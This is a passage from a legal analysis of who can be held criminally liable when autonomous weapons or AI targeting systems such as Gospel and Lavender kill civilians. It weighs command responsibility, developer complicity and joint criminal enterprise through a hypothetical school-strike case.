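Chengeta and Spadaro both accept that superiors remain liable for the crimes of the people under them, whether those people operate, program or develop weapons. A commander who discovers that a programmer under military command has deliberately programmed a weapon to attack civilians must stop its use. To convict a developer's superior, too, the prosecutor must first prove that the developer committed a crime.

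Spadaro also thinks the doctrine is a useful guide to what commanders should do before anything goes wrong. They should understand the weapon well enough to judge where it can lawfully operate, make sure that operators know how it can malfunction and how to switch it off, and collect reports on its attacks. The separate duty to take precautions before an attack calls for similar steps, but breaching that duty is not in itself an international crime.

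### "Digital subordinates" and the war in Gaza

*Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), a post on the law blog Justice in Conflict, argued that command responsibility and the other modes of liability must evolve to deal with autonomous warfare. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) makes a detailed proposal that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", which commanders must train and supervise much as they do soldiers. Training would mean designing and testing the system to comply with humanitarian law, and correcting its errors. Discipline would fall on the humans responsible for the system.

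Their main examples are two Israeli systems used in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel analyses surveillance data to recommend targets, including buildings. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on their similarity to known militants. According to press reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, Lavender at first flagged as many as 37,000 men, with an error rate of up to 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, up to 3,700 men were flagged wrongly. Analysts reportedly spent much of their brief review checking that the target was male, while commanders pressed for more targets.

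Both are decision-support systems, so the examples apply only partly to autonomous weapons. A superior who knows the error rate and still demands faster approvals is in much the same position as the general with the reports, and the evidence of what that superior knew would be similar. But with Lavender a human approves each target, so a court can examine a human subordinate's conduct. An analyst who honestly trusted the list may lack intent, in which case the superior escapes liability too. Scharf and Bazzy place discipline on humans partly because these systems do not make decisions autonomously. That reason does not apply to a weapon that attacks without further human intervention.

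Another of their examples hardly depends on AI. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. Because the officers knew about the buildings, a court could ask whether they had judged the expected harm to be excessive without treating the software as a subordinate.

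Scharf and Bazzy also extend command to developers, procurement officers and operators, arguing that each has authority over a different part of the system. Buchan and Tsagourias take a much narrower view. They would count a programmer as a commander only in very exceptional cases of joint control, and they expressly exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use. Their view fits the case law better. Courts have consistently held that influence, however strong, is not effective control, and the ICC has required control at least when the crimes were about to be committed. The engineer in the school case had finished work before the mission and could not recall the weapon. An engineer who was still adjusting its targeting during the battle would more plausibly count as a commander.

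Scharf and Bazzy oppose some writers' proposal to make people strictly liable for what these systems do. International criminal law has traditionally treated moral fault as essential to serious crimes, and they believe strict liability would require a new humanitarian treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. Governments are reluctant to accept new restrictions, and renegotiation could weaken the existing Geneva Conventions. Scharf and Bazzy also reject Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake's attempt to derive strict liability from joint criminal enterprise, since even its widest form requires that the crime was foreseeable.

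These are good reasons, but the one about amendments also counts against "digital subordinates". Scharf and Bazzy say that judges could adopt the idea without new legal instruments, by treating the system as something like an unindicted co-perpetrator. Unlike a machine, however, an unindicted human accomplice has still committed a crime. Coco identifies the same obstacle, since he regards AI systems as tools and says that only legal persons capable of a guilty mind can at present commit the crimes that the doctrine requires. In his version of the school case, he thinks it is unclear whether the doctrine could apply to the general. The better view is that it could not, because the ICC has a duty to interpret crimes strictly.

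### The weapon as an innocent agent

Jain (2016) observes in *Autonomous weapons systems* that an autonomous weapon is partly like a weapon and partly like a combatant. Criminal law already has trouble placing blame when a group or corporation acts, when a dangerous animal does the harm, or when the person who acted is a child or is insane. Jain thinks autonomous weapons raise problems common to all these situations. The machine is a poor candidate for punishment, and arguably cannot act in a way that deserves it. Several people may be responsible instead, including programmers, sellers, commanders, the soldiers who deploy the weapon and the politicians who authorise it.

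Jain concludes that no single account of responsibility covers everyone involved, and proposes that their actions create a web of overlapping chains of responsibility, some criminal and some civil. Spadaro counts her among the scholars who would reshape command responsibility to cover some forms of machine wrongdoing. The idea of a web suits the problem of many hands, but it is not enough to convict anyone, because a criminal court judges each defendant separately and cannot combine the engineer's knowledge with the general's order to convict either of them. The civil chains, like Crootof's war torts, could at least lead to compensation.

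IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a blog essay on Jain's chapter, points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. One such doctrine is perpetration through another person, which Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute applies "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". In the standard example, a nurse kills a patient with poison that a man told her was medicine. He is the murderer, and she is an innocent agent who has committed no crime. The doctrine also covers leaders who commit crimes through an organisation they control.

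Several scholars have suggested that an autonomous weapon could take the nurse's place. Nobody would then have to prove a crime by the weapon, the requirement on which command responsibility fails. Coco objects that the Statute requires another *person*. An innocent agent is someone the perpetrator uses like an instrument, whereas the weapon "*is* an instrument". He would treat the user as a direct perpetrator, like someone who pulls a trigger. He adds that the choice has little practical effect, since the user counts as a perpetrator either way.

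He is right on both points, and the second explains why treating the weapon as an innocent agent does not help convict the general. The agent may be innocent, but the person behind it must have the full state of mind that the crime requires. The man with the poison knew what was in the bottle, whereas the general did not know that the weapon would attack a school.

The doctrine would apply if the general had deceived a human being. Suppose the general knew the building was a school but told the operator it was a barracks and gave an order to enter it as a target. The operator would then be an innocent agent in the ordinary sense, and the general would be guilty of attacking civilians through another person, whatever weapon made the strike.

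## The developer: guilt for work done before the attack

The engineer in the school case gave no order and could not have stopped the weapon, but the engineer's software determined what would count as an enemy compound. In a 2014 article, Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack explained why developers matter more as weapons become more autonomous. A soldier with a rifle judges on the spot whether a building is a lawful target, whereas part of that judgment is already in an autonomous weapon's code. Operators in the field lose control, and "more control will be exercised by developers of the control software" (quoted in Winter 2021, *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*). At some point, no one can reasonably claim that the operator alone decided to strike.

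But influence over a weapon does not make anyone guilty of a crime. McFarland and McCormack examined the modes of liability most likely to fit developers and found serious obstacles in statute and case law, starting with when the work was done.

### Work finished before the war

A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict. Peretko's *The Act of Killing* reports McFarland and McCormack's point that developing a weapon in peacetime, or in the run-up to a war, falls outside that conflict. According to a post on the law blog Rethinking SLIC, programmers' work will therefore usually not meet this requirement.

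That conclusion is too broad. If the engineer is charged with helping someone else commit a crime, the crime, rather than the help, must be connected to the war. Coco cites tribunal judgments accepting that help can be remote from the crime in time and place. The objection is stronger if the engineer is charged with personally committing the crime. Even then, a prosecutor could compare the engineer to someone who, in peacetime, hides a time bomb set to explode once the fighting starts. The objection also applies only to developers who finish their work before the conflict. An engineer who sends corrected targeting software to units at the front is working during it.

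Developing the weapon is not usually an offence in itself. Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but Winter notes that there is no general ban on developing one whose use would be unlawful. (Biological weapons are an exception.) The prosecutor must therefore connect the engineer to a particular attack.

### Programming the crime

To be guilty by direct commission, a developer must carry out the attack, using the weapon as a tool, with the intent the crime requires. Winter's example is a rogue programmer in the military who alters the code so that the weapon misidentifies civilians as fighters. Coco imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the data used to train an enemy's targeting system, so that the enemy's weapon strikes civilian areas. He thinks the specialist could be a direct perpetrator, provided corrupting the data counts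 as an "attack".

If soldiers launch a sabotaged weapon in good faith, the saboteur may also be guilty of committing the crime through another person. Coco's objection to treating the machine as an innocent agent does not apply, because the innocent agents here are the soldiers. They also launch the weapon during the war, so the date of the programming should matter less.

Sabotage cases are legally simple but probably rare. Winter points out that programmers have little to gain from sabotage and work in teams whose members would probably notice it. The engineer in the school case wanted the weapon to work. The engineer knew that it sometimes failed, but that knowledge, like the general's, falls short of the near certainty that Article 30 requires.

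The engineer could plead ignorance only up to a point. Justice in Conflict notes that even developers often cannot fully explain an AI system's output, but someone who has watched the weapon mistake civilians for fighters in tests knows that it happens, even without knowing why. If the engineer had simply tested too little, there would be no war crime, since negligence is generally not enough.

### A shared plan

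To convict someone of joint commission, the ICC must find that the common plan was virtually certain to lead to a crime and that the plan would have failed without the accused's contribution. The accused must also have had the state of mind required for the crime, and have known that the plan would lead to it and that their contribution was essential.

Coco adapts the school case to show how this could work. A data analyst manipulates data to conceal the weapon's false positives, a software engineer overrides its safeguards, and the general authorises the strike. If all three collaborate intentionally, each is a perpetrator, even though only the general gave an order.

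In the original case, the engineer's contribution may well have been essential, since the weapon could not have flown without targeting software. But the engineer and the general shared a plan to build and use a weapon against enemy fighters. Their plan carried a risk of hitting civilians, but that risk was far below virtual certainty.

### Helping: knowledge or purpose

Aiding and abetting seems the natural charge against a supplier. Winter writes that McFarland and McCormack assumed it would apply to developers much as it had to the men who supplied Zyklon B, the poison gas used in Nazi extermination camps.

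Under the case law of the UN tribunals and the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a helper is guilty only if the help had a substantial effect on the crime and the helper knew they were assisting a crime. The helper need not have shared the criminal's intent or agreed to anything beforehand. In *Tadić* (1999), the ICTY's appeals chamber thought it was enough for the helper to be aware of the crime's essential elements. The Sierra Leone court applied a knowledge standard in 2013 when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, for assisting rebels in Sierra Leone.

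Winter nevertheless thinks that developers will rarely be liable for aiding and abetting, because the judges in *Tadić* also described the helper's acts as "specifically directed" to assisting a particular crime. Few programmers direct their work at a particular crime. But this part of Winter's argument relies on a requirement that later judges abandoned. Although the ICTY used it to acquit the Yugoslav general Momčilo Perišić in 2013, the judges in *Taylor* declined to follow it, and another ICTY appeals bench rejected it in 2014.

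Convicting a supplier is harder under the Rome Statute. Article 25(3)(c) includes "providing the means" for a crime, which fits a weapons supplier well, but it requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A company manager who sells a weapon to make money, knowing that the buyer will misuse it, may not have that purpose. Aksenova (2021), in *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law*, argues that recent ICC decisions are moving towards the general customary standard despite the difference in wording. But a defence lawyer could rely on the text of the Statute and the rule that judges must interpret it strictly.

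Article 25(3)(d) offers prosecutors a way around the problem. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, if they either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose or act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". Under the second option, the supplier's motive does not matter. In 2014 the ICC used this second option to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on a village, largely because he had helped supply the attackers with arms.

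Coco thinks the provision could apply to a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system for a client, knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes. But the provision requires a "group of persons", so a fleet of autonomous weapons would not count. In the school case, the army is such a group, but its purpose was to fight enemy forces rather than to attack civilians.

### When there is no crime to assist

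All these forms of helping depend on a crime by someone else. If the general and the operator both lacked the required state of mind, neither committed a war crime by destroying the school, so the engineer cannot have aided one. At the ICC, the general would probably escape conviction for attacking civilians, and the engineer would then escape conviction as an accessory.

A court that accepted recklessness could find that the general had committed a crime, and the engineer's software had a substantial effect on that crime. But the prosecutor would still need to prove that the engineer knew its essential facts, including the general's willingness to accept civilian deaths. The engineer knew about the fault, but had no reason to assume that the army would ignore the reports unless the general had told the engineer they would make no difference.

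This dependence on another person's crime matters less when the developer has the guilty mind. A developer who knows that a weapon will attack civilians, and lets unsuspecting soldiers launch it, can be charged as the perpetrator instead. Developers who took a serious risk without intending the result or regarding it as nearly certain still cannot be convicted.

### Joint criminal enterprise

Winter tries to reach such developers through the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which makes people answer for crimes that went beyond their plan. Winter breaks it down into five components:

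1. The accused shared a common criminal purpose with others.
2. Someone in the group committed a crime outside that purpose.
3. That crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of carrying out the purpose.
4. The accused was aware that it might happen.
5. The accused nevertheless acted to further the purpose.

The fourth component is the attraction, because awareness of a possibility is far easier to prove than awareness of a near certainty. In *Stakić*, for example, the ICTY considered a convoy of Muslim prisoners guarded by a platoon of mostly convicted criminals. Anyone who knew of these arrangements had accepted the likelihood that prisoners would be seriously harmed, even if nobody could say which ones.

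Winter separates three groups of developers. Those in the armed forces usually know what the operation is for, and Winter would have courts presume that they foresee violations. Courts would presume the opposite for programmers of ordinary commercial software, since their code may end up in a weapon without their knowledge. They would apply no presumption to defence contractors, because some work closely with officers while others know little about the customer.

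A developer might argue that nobody can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. Winter doubts this defence and suggests that machine learning could make weapons more predictable than soldiers, citing AlphaGo, a program that won 99.8% of its games of Go against rival programs. The example is weak because Go's rules and board never change, whereas a weapon may encounter buildings and people unlike any in its training data. For the engineer in the school case, the test results are better evidence of what was foreseeable than any general claim about machine learning.

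The first component is a bigger problem for the proposal. Winter correctly says that the plan itself must be criminal, and that a lawful plan that later goes wrong is not enough. But Winter also says that military developers' likely common purpose is to prepare to engage enemy forces in a conflict, which is not a crime. Unless the developers and the army were also planning something like ethnic cleansing, there is no criminal enterprise for the school attack to extend.

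Coco also objects that a shared plan is difficult to prove when developers may have contributed months or years before the weapon was used, and that the second component requires a crime by a person. Winter accepts that the case against the developer fails if the case against the principal does. ICC judges have avoided the doctrine, and a court in Cambodia questioned in 2010 whether the doctrine's extended form was ever part of customary law.

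The doctrine may also be unfair. The legal scholar Mohamed Badar has criticised it for making it easier to convict a member of an enterprise, who need only be aware of a risk, than someone who aids a crime, who must know about it. Winter answers that aiding is the more serious charge, but the ICTY treated members of a joint criminal enterprise as having committed the crime and generally gave lower sentences for aiding. Badar's criticism therefore stands, and it is a good reason not to revive the doctrine just to convict programmers.

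### One engineer among many

"The engineer" is a simplification, since one team may collect the training images, another write the software and a third test it, while a manager decides whether to deliver the weapon. A prosecutor has to find one person who both contributed enough and knew enough to be convicted.

Marta Bo proposes tracing the chain of events that led to the crime to decide whether a programmer controlled what an autonomous system did. The programmer had control if the harm came from a risk they could foresee and influence. Some risks are beyond any programmer's control, but a programmer's control can extend into the period when the system is in use. On this test, a fault that appeared in testing is a much better basis for blame than one that first appeared in battle. Control only connects the programmer to the harm, so the prosecutor still has to prove the programmer's state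 of mind.

A developer's guilt also depends on whether they could have fixed the fault or held back the software. In 1946, a British military court tried three men from the firm that had supplied Zyklon B. It convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, but acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician who had no power over the sales. A junior engineer who reported the test results and saw a manager approve delivery anyway would have a similar defence.

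Prosecutors in ordinary criminal cases have faced the same choice between users and developers. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and ended their investigation of the company. The ICC cannot try companies because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute in 1998 decided against a French proposal to include them. Aksenova explains that many countries did not recognise corporate criminal liability, which would have caused difficulties for a court designed to complement national ones. Company officials can still be tried as individuals, but what a company's employees know collectively is of little use in prosecuting any one person.

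### The request over arms sales to Yemen

The closest real comparison concerns conventional weapons. In 2019 a group of non-governmental organisations, including the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and Amnesty International, asked the ICC's prosecutor to examine companies from Germany, Italy, Spain, France and Britain that had supplied fighter jets and other equipment to the Saudi- and Emirati-led coalition bombing Yemen. The organisations argued that company officials were complicit in attacks on civilians.

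The request relied on Article 25(3)(c), so the officials' purpose would be in dispute. Aksenova suggests Article 25(3)(d) might apply too. Neither Yemen nor the two states leading the coalition had joined the court, but the suppliers' home countries had, so the court has jurisdiction over those countries' nationals even if it cannot try the pilots.

When Aksenova's article appeared in March 2021, the request had not reached a preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation. She discussed objections that might prevent it from reaching that stage. The request has produced no judgment on what an arms supplier must know or want.

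A case against the suppliers would be easier in one respect than a case against the engineer, because human pilots and commanders chose the targets in Yemen and a prosecutor could look for a guilty mind among them. The Yemen request also shows why continued supply matters. A company that keeps sending parts or software updates after credible reports of attacks on civilians has a harder time claiming that it did not know how the buyer would behave than a company that delivered only once.

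### Two changes to the school case

Suppose the engineer hid the test results from the army to avoid losing the contract. This is worse conduct than disclosing them, but it makes a conviction as an accessory less likely, because soldiers who do not know about a fault are less likely to have a guilty mind, so there may be no crime to assist. In the school case the general had other reports, but the engineer did not know that and believed the army was unaware of the fault. An engineer who disclosed the fault, heard the general say that civilian deaths did not matter and delivered the software anyway would be easier to convict of aiding a reckless attack, provided the court accepted that a reckless attack can be a war crime.

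The prosecutor could instead argue that the engineer committed the crime through the deceived soldiers. This would fail at the ICC because the engineer was not nearly certain that the crime would follow. The argument is at least plausible in courts where accepting a risk is enough for guilt, although the engineer would reply that hiding a defect is not the same as directing an attack. A national prosecutor might have a better chance with ordinary offences such as fraud or manslaughter.

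Suppose the engineer hid nothing but knew that the buyer deliberately attacked civilians. If the buyer used the weapon for such attacks, human beings would have committed those crimes and the engineer would have knowingly helped them. That would satisfy the tribunals' test for aiding, and probably Article 25(3)(d). The engineer would still not be guilty over the strike on the school if it was an honest mistake.

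The table compares the engineer's position in the three versions. The last column covers the buyer's deliberate attacks, not the mistaken strike on the school.

| Mode of liability | Original case | Hid the test results | Knew the buyer attacked civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commission, or commission through the soldiers | No | Not at the ICC; arguable where accepting a risk is enough | No, unless the engineer programmed the attacks |
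| Joint commission | No | No | Only if the engineer joined the plan |
| Aiding, under the tribunals' test | Only if the general's recklessness was a crime and the engineer knew of it | No | Yes |
| Aiding, under Article 25(3)(c) | No | No | Doubtful without a purpose of helping |
| Contributing to a group crime, under Article 25(3)(d) | No | No | Probably |
| Extended joint criminal enterprise, where a court accepts it | No | No | Only if the engineer shared the criminal purpose, and then also for foreseeable further crimes |
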